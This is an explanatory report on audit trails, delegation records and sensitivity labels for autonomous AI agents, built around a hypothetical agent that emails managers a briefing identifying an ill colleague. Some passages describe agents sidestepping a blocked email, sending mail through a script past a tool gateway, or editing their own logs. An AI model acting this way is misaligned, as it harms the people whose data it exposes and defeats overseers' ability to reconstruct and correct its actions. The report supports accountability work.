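# Audit trails for autonomous AI agents and the tracking of data sensitivity when AI combines information

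## What are audit trails and sensitivity labels, and why do AI agents make both harder?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which a third party can reconstruct actions in a computer system, check them against policy and assign responsibility for them. A sensitivity label is a mark on data, such as Internal or Restricted, that governs who may see the data and where it may go. Organisations relied on both long before AI, and both developed around human work. An audit trail might show which employee opened a file, and a label reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the document.

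AI agents fit this arrangement badly. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing its own next steps towards a goal. Given a one-sentence instruction, it can open a dozen files, summarise them and email the summary to a whole department. The organisation may later need to establish what the agent did, on whose authority and with what data. It also needs to know how sensitive the summary is. The files' labels are not enough to determine this, because harmless pieces of information can together disclose something that none of them disclosed alone. Nobody can judge the sensitivity of a combination without a trustworthy record of what went into it, so labelling the summary depends on the audit trail.

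### One turn of the loop

A chatbot answers a question and stops. This exchange uses no outside data and changes nothing in the world, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents. In an agent, the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats these steps until it has finished the task.

The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. It assembles the model's input, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used programming agents, are harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as everything the model needs but does not supply itself, and notes that writers on the subject have not settled on one definition. Some use "scaffold" for the parts that exist before a run starts,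 such as the instructions and the list of tools. In practice, the harness keeps rebuilding those parts during the run, so this report uses "harness" for both.

A tool call is a model's structured request for software to do something, such as read a file or send an email. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Suppose an employee asks an agent for a briefing on the company's staffing. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool and its inputs. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool (say, one that reads files) and gives its arguments (here, the location of the staff directory). The directory stays unopened until the harness extracts the arguments and opens it with whatever permissions the harness holds. The harness then sends the model a new request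 containing the whole conversation so far and the directory's contents, which completes one turn. The model uses this longer input to produce either another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

This design mostly makes record-keeping easier. The agent affects the outside world only through software that engineers can modify, so they can make the harness record every request and result. Tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers are an exception. With Anthropic's web search, one request from a customer's application can trigger several searches before the provider responds, and the customer depends on that response to learn what ran.

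The audit trail should also record the harness, because it affects what the agent does. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on programming agents, points out that a new version of the harness can change which tools are available, how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, or when the loop stops, even if the model stays the same. A log that names only the model therefore does not identify the system that acted.

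### What an audit trail is for

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit trail as a chronological record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the events leading up to an operation and to follow it through to its result. A long list of timestamps does not meet this definition if nobody can reconstruct the events from it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) begins with an ordinary office case. An agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company wants to know what happened, whether any policy was broken, and who or what was responsible.

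Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a company reaches it when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed the rules and, if not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a property of the system, which is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to reach that verdict. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it and assigning responsibility. A company can audit diligently and still reach no verdict if the system isn't auditable. For example, if policy requires a person to approve every outgoing email but the log doesn't record approvals, the auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains.

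Most agent systems already produce logs, but these are not necessarily audit trails. Developers write debugging logs to find out why a program failed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) criticises the common practice of tagging such a log "compliance". It defines audit records more strictly, as evidence for settling a dispute. The records must follow one fixed format across the whole system, and the system's design must ensure that they are complete. Any later changes to them must be detectable, and investigators must still be able to use them when some information is missing. Few systems would meet this standard today.

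*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found the same gap in a collection of published agent systems. Their traces helped developers reproduce failures and helped evaluators score tasks, and could be technically complete for those purposes. Yet a history of tool calls may show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data. Often, the person whose account or work the agent had changed had no equivalent record at all. Keeping everything does not close the gap, and a log detailed enough to answer every question also exposes private records and passwords to whoever reads it.

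A live monitor watches the agent while it works and may block an action before it takes effect. Blocking arguably matters more than any record, since a blocked email harms nobody, but a monitor that stops 99 bad emails out of 100 still leaves the company with one to explain. Nian and colleagues accept the value of blocking but argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. They also argue that better-behaved models won't make audits unnecessary, because many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals, and even a perfectly aligned model leaves nothing to examine if the system around it keeps poor records. In this part of their position paper, they argue from the meaning of the terms, without an experiment, and on that basis the argument is hard to fault.

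### What a sensitivity label does

A typical company uses four labels. Public material may go to anyone, Internal material to any employee, Confidential material to the teams that need it, and Restricted material to a short list of people. The names vary. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, which documents the labels in its Office programs, gives Personal, Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential as examples.

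Microsoft's software writes a sensitivity label as readable text into the metadata of a file or email, the information stored with its contents, so that the label stays with the file wherever somebody saves it and other programs can act on it. A label can turn on encryption, add a watermark or limit who may edit and copy. Each item carries one label. Labels are ranked by priority, normally from least to most restrictive, and an employee who wants to replace a label with a lower one may have to give a reason. Microsoft advises companies to use few labels, because in real deployments labeling became noticeably less effective once users had more than five main labels to choose from.

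Governments also use sensitivity labels. The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Everything else is Unclassified. "Confidential" is therefore the lowest level of classified information, although it is near the top of a company's scale. A company label mostly describes who the information is for, while a government classification describes the harm a leak could cause.

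Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, already uses sensitivity labels. When a conversation draws on several items with different labels, Copilot shows the user the one with the highest priority. Where Copilot and its agents can pass a label on to new content, they also choose the highest-priority one. This is a reasonable default because it stops a summary of a Highly Confidential file from circulating as General. But it assumes that combining sources never produces a text more sensitive than the most sensitive source.

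### What agents change

Agents make audit trails harder first because they take many steps that nobody ordered. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. The percentages are approximate because a model sorted the decisions by reading transcripts. The study covered only programming sessions in which a person took part. It left out the substantial share of use in which the agent runs without anyone in conversation with it, and records of those runs contain even fewer human decisions.

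A harness can ask a person for permission before each action, which leaves a record of human consent, but this practice is becoming less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users had approved 97% of such requests, which suggests they acted more from habit than scrutiny, and announced that an automated check would review actions instead on several subscription plans. The company had tested the change by planting one clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check may well be the better safeguard, but it records only a decision made by software, whereas the old record could identify the person who approved the action.

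An agent also needs an account with the right permissions to open a file or send an email, and companies often lend it an existing one. If that account belongs to an employee, the file server records that the employee opened the file. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a survey in which 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity, and only 36% gave an agent its own identity. Many organisations mixed several approaches. The press release for the same survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey and has an interest in the problem looking large.

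Agents make sensitivity labels harder to maintain because they rewrite what they read. When an employee forwards a spreadsheet, the label goes with it because it is part of the file. But an agent reads the contents into the model's input and produces new text, which has no label unless the harness carries it over. A search for copied passages can also miss the connection, since a paraphrase may share no phrases with its source.

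The data also passes through several other places before it reaches the final text. Lahjouji and Colaco list the database query the agent writes, the rows it returns, the arguments of the agent's tool calls and the notes the agent keeps for itself. They add that notes from one session can surface in another, for a different user. A company could put its privacy filter on a chatbot's answer, but there is no single place to put one for an agent. The more the agent does by itself, the less of the process its user sees. People then paste the output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which Nian and colleagues observe routinely strip any remaining information about where it came from.

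### The staffing briefing

In a hypothetical case that combines these difficulties, a company of 10,000 people asks an agent for a weekly staffing briefing without saying which sources to use. One week the agent chooses to read an anonymised staff survey, the staff directory and a calendar of starting dates. Each is labelled Internal, which is defensible for each source individually.

One comment in the survey mentions its author's illness. It gives no name, but the office, profession and starting month it mentions are enough to identify the author when combined with the other two sources. The briefing names the author, and the agent emails it to all managers.

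There was no attacker, and the agent opened nothing off limits to an ordinary employee. When the author complains, the company faces two questions. Can anyone reconstruct what happened, including which sources the agent read, which of them supplied the name, and on whose authority the email went out? And what label should the briefing have carried, given that the highest label on any of its sources was Internal?

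## What has to be recorded to reconstruct an action nobody ordered?

The employee whose illness appeared in the staffing briefing has complained, and the company owes them an answer that would hold up if challenged. Nian and colleagues divide such an answer into five parts: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and why anyone should believe the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the audit trail, so if the trail lacks one of these properties, the answer is incomplete or open to doubt.

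### Five conditions

*Action recoverability* means the trail holds enough detail to establish what the agent did. It covers actions a policy could apply to, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. A log can list all of these actions and still lack that detail. If the entry for the staff survey reads only "file tool called", nobody can tell which file the agent opened or what it contained.

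Nian and colleagues therefore measure coverage and fidelity separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary details recorded for each logged action. Suppose the agent read three sources, tried to email the briefing to the whole company but was blocked by a mail rule, and then emailed all managers instead. A log with an entry for each of these five actions has full coverage. If an auditor needs four details about each action and each entry holds one of them, fidelity is 25%.

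*Lifecycle coverage* means that the trail includes every phase of the run, even those that came to nothing. If the log showed only the successful email, the run would look clean. The blocked attempt matters because the agent may have narrowed the list of recipients either to correct a mistake or to get past the rule. Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers as identifiable phases. They also count how much is missing, since a log that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand. They leave open how an auditor can tell whether a missing approval entry means that nobody approved or that the approval wasn't logged. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might settle this.

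*Policy checkability* means the trail contains the fields an auditor needs to determine compliance. *Responsibility attribution* means the auditor can follow the delegation chain, the sequence through which authority passed from a person to agents and tools. The auditor can't do this if the log records that one agent queried a database but not that another agent gave it the task. *Evidence integrity* means an auditor can detect later changes to the trail. Without it, the other four properties are of little use, because an administrator could have rewritten the entries after the complaint.

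The five conditions are a sensible checklist but not a proven minimum. Nian and colleagues derive them from the parts of a verdict and argue informally that no sixth is needed. They don't say what level of coverage or fidelity is good enough, and they have not yet completed a full audit of a deployed system.

### A missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the company has a rule that an agent may not send an email after reading survey data without a person's approval. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know which data the agent read, whether it sent an email, which came first, and whether a person approved the email. Nian and colleagues call this rule a structural policy, meaning a program could check it from recorded fields alone. The check can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record has too little information to tell.

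If the log's format has no place for approvals, an auditor cannot determine whether the rule was followed. The auditor can establish that the agent read the survey and then sent the email, but not whether anyone approved it.

Proposition 1 in the paper states this generally. An auditor needs a certain set of fields to decide each rule, and only some steps of the run could supply them. If one needed field is missing from the entries for all of those steps, the rule is undecidable, because a decision requires the complete set. The company can't solve the problem by logging more events of the same kind, since those entries would lack the same field. Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, but it means in practice that a company has to work out its log fields from its rules before the agent runs.

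If the log has an approval field and the entry reads "none", the agent broke the rule, but if the format has no such field, someone may have given approval in a chat window that nobody logged. The proposition is slightly too strict, since a complete log showing that the agent never opened the survey would settle the matter without an approval field. In the briefing case the agent did open it, so without that field the log can't show whether the agent broke the rule.

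Later analysis can fill only some gaps. Nian and colleagues describe a method that plants a statistical signal in each agent's text while the model writes it. In runs with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24% when the researchers removed every agent identifier. Even a perfect version would show only which agent wrote a passage, and could not reveal an approval that left no trace in the text.

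The approval rule also only approximates what the company cares about. A manager might have approved the email without noticing that it identified a survey respondent, and the agent would then have complied with the rule. A rule against revealing anything that could identify a respondent depends on what the text means to someone who holds other information. Nian and colleagues leave such rules outside their framework. For these rules, a record can at most preserve the material a later judge would need.

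### A full record of the email

The table shows what an adequate entry for the email might contain. The values are invented.

| Field | Entry for the email | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 07:02:14 UTC for the request and 07:02:15 for the result | The email came after the agent had read the survey |
| Agent and versions | Briefing agent, instance 4, with the versions of its model and harness | Which system acted |
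| Trigger | Weekly schedule, which a personnel manager set up in March | Nobody started this particular run |
| Input references | Staff survey, version 3; staff directory, that morning's copy; starting dates, version 11 | What the model had in its input when it wrote the briefing |
| Arguments | The "all managers" list, 640 addresses at the time, and a reference to a stored copy of the text | What the agent asked to send, and to whom |
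| Result | The mail server accepted the message and returned an identifier | The email left the company's software |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the mail rules, which check recipients only | Which rules the software applied |
| Approval | None requested | Nobody approved this email |
| Source labels | Internal, Internal, Internal | How sensitive each source was officially, at that moment |
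| Previous step | Entry 4: email to the whole company, blocked | This was a second attempt |

With this entry, an investigator could determine that the agent broke the approval rule. The software allowed the email because the mail rules did not check for survey data. The investigator could therefore distinguish the agent's failure from the gap in the company's checks.

Several fields need more precision than they usually get. A staff directory changes daily, so a record that says only "the staff directory" would lead the auditor to a different version from the one the agent read. The mailing list's membership may also have changed by the time anyone asks who received the briefing. The record should give the labels in force when the agent read the sources, because the company may well relabel the survey after the complaint.

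The link to the previous step gives the order of events but does not show which earlier steps an action relied on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, represents a run as a graph. The nodes are documents, tool results, reasoning steps and actions, and the connections show how one affected another. The survey also distinguishes influence from support, because a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

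Input references are a limited version of such a graph. The harness can record that the survey, the directory and the starting dates were all in the model's input, but not which of them the model used to arrive at the name. The list therefore shows everything that could have gone into the briefing, and anyone judging the combination needs at least that.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, including filters, along with the model's written reasoning. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the exact system version and settings such as the random seed. Even a complete activity log can miss facts about the tools. For example, screenshots of an agent's browser session may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier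 session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record each tool's state before, during and after use, and how the agent gained access to it.

### Blocked attempts and scheduled runs

What a log entry can prove depends partly on when the software writes it. A "denied" entry written after the event is weak evidence that any check was in place to stop the agent. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard format for agent logs, therefore requires each entry to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. Entries for decisions to deny an action or refer it to a person must be written before the action.

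For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the proposal requires two entries for any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or delegates work. One records the decision to allow the action and the other records the outcome. If a crash leaves the first entry without the second, the log still shows that the agent had permission and that the outcome is unknown. The format also has codes for why an action was denied, such as a missing permission or an action out of sequence. An auditor who finds a retry can then compare what the agent changed with the reason for the denial.

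When no person starts a run, the log needs an entry recording what did. In Sharif's format, every session opens with an entry that can state whether a schedule, a person or a policy started the agent. If a schedule did, the entry should also identify who created it, or the trail won't lead back to a person. When one agent hands work to another, an entry must name the receiving agent. If the work splits into parallel paths, each path gets its own session, and the parent session must refer to it.

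### Two unfinished formats

Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. They identify the entry, the session, the agent and the agent's version. They also record the time and the action's type, details and outcome, and link each entry to the previous one. The model's name is optional, which is odd given how much depends on the model. The format has entries for referring a decision to a person and for a person overriding the agent, but no separate field for a routine approval.

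The format forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text and that nobody can turn back into the text. An investigator who already has a copy of the briefing can confirm that it matches the one the agent sent, but can't read the briefing from the log. The format also hashes the arguments the agent passes to its tools, including the recipients of an email. An investigator can therefore use the log to check whether the agent used only permitted tools, but not whether it emailed only permitted recipients. Companies may keep the raw content in a separate system with its own access controls, and they will have to if they want to investigate incidents.

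OpenTelemetry, an open-source software monitoring project, defines common names for the measurements that programs emit, so that different monitoring products can read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover agents' tool calls, among other operations (a span is the timed record of one operation). The record of a tool call should include the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Arguments, results and the identifiers of documents the agent retrieved are recorded only if the user switches them on. The conventions advise against capturing prompts and outputs by default because they are large and often sensitive. For production systems that handle sensitive data, they recommend storing prompts and outputs externally and putting references to them in the log.

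A company that accepts the defaults will therefore have a log with high coverage and low fidelity. The tool record also has no fields for a policy decision or an approval. It describes the execution of a tool, so a call that a check refused may leave no such record. These omissions are reasonable in a format for finding slow or broken software, but they make the log a poor basis for settling a dispute. Neither Sharif's field list nor OpenTelemetry's records of model calls, retrieval and tool use include the sensitivity labels of the sources, so a company that wants them must add its own fields.

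Neither format is a finished standard. Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI, published the second version as an Internet-Draft on 19 August 2026. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. This draft expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF's tracker listed the first version, from March, as an individual submission outside any of the organisation's publication streams.

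OpenTelemetry has moved its conventions for generative AI to their own repository, and still marked them as "Development" in May 2026. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, also describes them as in development. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's history of the conventions, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Anyone who keeps logs in this format for years should store the format's version with each entry, or later readers may misread the fields.

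### Where to capture the record

A company can record the briefing email in five places, and each gives a different partial view.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's full input and its reply, including the request to send the email, and any tools that run on the provider's servers | Whether the harness carried out the request |
| Harness | Instructions, tool calls, results, retries and approvals | What a program does once the harness has started it |
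| Tool gateway | Every call that passes through it, with the arguments and the decision | Calls that take another route, and most of the model's input |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made | The purpose of an action, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |
| Receiving service | The effect, such as the message a mail server accepted | Why the message was sent, and often whether an agent or an employee sent it |

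The differences show up when an agent takes an indirect route. Suppose it writes and runs a short script that sends the briefing. The harness records that the agent ran a script. A tool gateway, which is a checkpoint between agents and their tools, records nothing, because the agent never called the email tool. The operating system records a connection to the mail server. The mail server has the message itself, under the account of the employee the agent was working for.

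Designers of agent security systems face the same problem when they try to prevent actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that confining an agent's processes and network requests covers routes that checks on tool calls may miss. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes agent software that checks tool calls in the harness and inspects the traffic between agent and model, partly to catch tool-call requests that bypass the first check. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), other designs control the network boundary, on the reasoning that most actions with lasting effects eventually need an outgoing request. Such controls would catch the script's email but not the deletion of a local file.

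If a company can record at only one point, the harness is the best choice for reconstructing a run, because only the harness handles the instructions, sources, attempts and results together. But the harness sits close to the agent, and an agent that can edit files on the machine where it runs may be able to edit the log too. Sharif accepts self-recording only at the two lowest of five trust levels and recommends a separate component, such as a gateway, for the higher levels. The company still owns that component, though, and may have its own reasons to want gaps in the log.

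A gateway is therefore a good second source. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on company servers, treats the boundary between agent and tools as the most important point of control. Its gateway sends details of the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy engine for a decision. It then logs the call with that decision and an identifier shared with records from other parts of the system. Without the shared identifier, an investigator has to match the harness log with the mail server's log by time and account name, which is guesswork if several agents use the same account.

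### What recording costs and what systems do now

Recording at a gateway adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call before it runs, applies the company's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed log entry for each decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Most of it probably comes from the checks and the round trip over the network. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a design that places similar checks in the operating system's core, reports that writing the log entry itself takes 0.73 microseconds.

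Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. The false alarms may be the bigger nuisance. An agent that takes ten actions per prompt, as Claude Code did on average in Anthropic's study, would have a legitimate call stopped in about one prompt out of nine, assuming that errors are independent. Aegis records the tool, arguments, result and decision, but only part of the delegation chain. Some of the same researchers built it, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group has replicated the figures. Still, the delay is so small that speed is a weak reason for not keeping records.

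It is harder to establish how well current systems meet the five conditions. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects with another of their own tools and counted 617 findings, 269 of which the tool rated critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. These findings are security flaws, so the count does not measure auditability. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but a program with a serious security flaw can still keep an excellent log.

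The total of 617 findings may also be too high. The tool placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. A later version of the tool produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and then classified 615 of them as probable false alarms. Most of those reflected a deliberate design choice in how OpenClaw trusts its extensions, so the false-alarm rate may not be the same for the six projects.

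Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they surveyed reported protecting traces from alteration, and that none of the benchmarks they catalogued tested a complete chain from sources to outcome. Nian and colleagues found that no earlier work they compared on evaluating, monitoring and auditing AI met all five of their conditions. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* placed only one paper in its category for provenance and auditability, and that paper uses records of past runs to flag unusual behaviour, not to assign responsibility.

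All of this concerns research systems and public code. Companies that run agents commercially may keep better or worse internal records than open-source projects do.

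## Who acted, on whose authority and for what reason?

The staffing briefing was sent outside the company from the account of the personnel manager who, in March, had scheduled the agent to run every week. The mail server's log therefore lists this manager as the sender of an email to 640 people at 07:02 on a Monday. The entry would look the same if the manager had typed the email, had asked the agent to send it that morning, or had done nothing that morning while the schedule started the agent.

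### One account, several possible senders

A password or access key proves only that whoever used it had it. If an employee gives their password or key to an agent, the server cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. If several people and agents share a service account, the log doesn't even narrow the search to one employee.

Investigators can look for circumstantial signs of whether an agent or the employee acted. Opening forty files in two seconds suggests software, though not necessarily an agent. But an agent that waits ten seconds between steps for the model to respond works at about human speed, and the employee may be using the same account at the same time.

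If every agent had its own account, the mail server would record which agent sent the email ("briefing agent, instance 4"), but not the person the agent was working for. The company could keep a list of which agent belongs to whom, but an auditor would have to trust that the list was correct on that Monday. The mail server also couldn't use the list to decide whether to accept the email.

### A signed delegation, step by step

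*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. The proposal extends two protocols already widely used on the internet. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service access to another, for example so that a calendar can read flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way for one service to confirm a user's identity to others.

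Both protocols work with tokens, which in this context are small signed data files and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models process. For the staffing briefing, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The manager logs in to the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins. The provider issues a *user ID token*, a signed statement of who the manager is.
2. The manager registers the briefing agent with the same provider. An *agent-ID token* then gives the agent a unique identifier and can also describe its capabilities and limits.
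3. The manager signs a *delegation token*. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the manager has withdrawn it. It also contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, which tie the permission to this manager and this agent.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the mail server along with the email.
5. The mail server checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permissions before it accepts the email. It can then log the agent, the manager and the delegation together.

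Defining the agent's permissions is the hard part. South and colleagues distinguish between limiting resources, such as files and databases, and limiting tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can enforce a rule that an agent may read one folder and not another, but a complete rule for an open-ended task is much harder to write. Instructions in plain language are easier to write, but a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts, and an attacker may get the model to ignore the instructions.

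South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the user's plain-language limits into formal rules about resources, which the user then checks. They concede that users may miss translation errors, especially in long policies. Even a perfect translation would not have helped in the briefing case, because the manager would have permitted the agent to read Internal files and email other managers, and every token would have been valid. The signature would prove that the manager authorised the agent to send such emails, but not that the manager expected one to identify a sick colleague.

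The scheme also has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately to each service the agent uses. Letting the agent present its delegation token directly could avoid this, but the service would have weaker assurance that the token is still valid. The identity provider can also see which services each agent contacts. South and colleagues discuss signed credentials that a service can verify without a central provider. These would be better for privacy but would need more work to support functions such as withdrawing a permission.

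A permission can also outlast the reason for it. The manager who set up the schedule in March may have changed jobs by autumn. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks at each use whether the authority is still current and whether the action fits within limits per transaction and in total. It issues a single-use credential only if both checks pass. The paper also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. An equivalent for email would tie the manager's signature to the exact text and recipients. That would be far stronger evidence, but somebody would have to sign every briefing, which the company set up the schedule to avoid.

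### Where the chain breaks

Delegation gets harder to follow when the agent passes work on. If the briefing agent asks a sub-agent to collect the staff data, and the sub-agent uses a tool that queries the personnel database, the delegation chain has four handovers. Each can go unrecorded in a different way.

| Handover | What the record needs | How the link gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to briefing agent | The schedule, its creator and the permissions it gave | The log begins when the run begins, so it has nothing from March |
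| Briefing agent to sub-agent | The task, the permissions passed on and both agents' identifiers | The sub-agent starts a new session with no reference to the first |
| Sub-agent to tool | The tool's version and the agent that selected it | The log names the tool but not how it came into the run |
| Tool to database | The agent and the manager behind the query | The tool logs in with its own account, and the database records only that |

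In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how fully a log records attribution chains. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain is in the log, and attribution chain depth is the average length of chain an auditor can recover. Completeness falls quickly as chains grow. If each of four handovers has a 95% chance of reaching the log, and the gaps are independent, 81% of actions will have a complete chain.

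Each handover can also change what the permission means. South and colleagues describe a project management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data. Alice passes on the user's limits in plain language, and Bob replies with a precise interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or Alice approves this interpretation, and it goes into the log, so an auditor can see how Bob understood the limits. But if Alice approves it, the log shows that one agent accepted another agent's interpretation of the user's instruction, which is rather weak evidence of what the user wanted.

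### The IETF draft

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (May 2026), Mirja Kuehlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT proposed a common structure for recording such chains across companies. Like Sharif's log format, their document is an Internet-Draft and has no official standing.

The draft has four types of record. *Interaction records* contain instructions, model responses and approvals. *Delegation records* show who gave authority to whom, for what and with which limits. *Authorisation transition records* show each change in an agent's permissions, including grants, approvals, withdrawals and expiry. *Action records* show what happened at the point where an action took effect. All the records from one run share an identifier, and each can refer to the event that led to it.

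An auditor could start with the action record for the briefing email and work backwards. That record might lead to a delegation record showing that the briefing agent allowed a sub-agent to send email until 07:30, and from there to the manager's instruction in March. The transition records would show what the agent had permission to do at 07:02, even if someone changed its permissions at 08:00. Most current logs can't show this, because they record a permission only when an agent uses it.

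The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, without a central observer. The service records the request as it received it, regardless of what the agent reports. If the agent's record listed 640 recipients and the mail server's listed 10,000, the auditor would see the mismatch. Participants may add themselves to the delegation chain but may not remove or reorder earlier participants.

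In the draft's examples, the log records the chain only as a list of names, without its cryptographic proof, which is in the access token that authorised the action. A company that discards expired tokens may therefore be unable to prove that the chain in its log is genuine.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone who keeps records colludes. It also weakens privacy, because an identifier that follows a task from company to company reveals roughly how large the task was and who took part. They suggest that a company replace the chain with an opaque identifier before a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to it. This is sensible, but an outside investigator would then need the company's cooperation to learn who started the task. Much of the architecture still needs further specifications, and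 the field names are placeholders. The May version of the draft was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

### Permission and cause

A complete delegation chain shows who had permission to act. Nian and colleagues point out that it does not show who caused the outcome, and they regard tracing causes across several agents as a largely open problem.

Suppose three sub-agents each fetched one source for the briefing: the survey comment about an illness, the staff directory and the starting dates. A fourth agent combined them and named the comment's author. The first three stayed within their permissions, and none could have identified the author from its own source. The fourth agent wrote the harmful sentence, but it relied on what the others had fetched. Nian and colleagues note that when an outcome arises from joint behaviour, the auditor has to recover a network of interactions instead of a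 single chain.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups: system factors, which come from how developers built the agent; contextual factors, which come from the task and its surroundings; and cognitive errors, which are the agent's failures to notice, understand or decide correctly. All three could apply to the briefing. The standing instructions may not have covered anonymity, the manager did not specify the sources, and the agent failed to recognise that it was identifying someone. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap, but they are useful because different people can fix each cause. A developer can change the instructions, and the manager can name the permitted sources.

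Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even with a good log. The Who&When benchmark consists of transcripts of failed multi-agent tasks in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, could find both. With the transcripts intact and every agent named, the model identified the responsible agent in 35% to 54% of cases, depending on how the transcript was presented, and the decisive mistake in only 13% to 26%. A current frontier model would probably do better, but these results suggest that identifying the responsible agent is much easier than identifying the mistake.

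Long logs add another difficulty, since software may have to shorten them before a model can analyse them. *CoLFA* (2026), which describes a method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, warns that compression and filtering can remove the details needed to check an explanation. Its method starts from the final result and works back through the handovers, keeping a separate record for each step. Any tracing method produces inferences. Wang and colleagues treat a record's origin as one of its attributes, and an audit trail should show which links the harness observed and which an analyst or a model inferred later.

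The law may hold someone responsible for an outcome they neither caused nor permitted. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a person or company can be liable for an act that a reasonable outsider would think they had authorised. They also cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's systems and held the airline responsible. In the situation the survey comment describes, the company is therefore probably responsible whichever sub-agent made the mistake, but it needs to know which one did to prevent a repeat.

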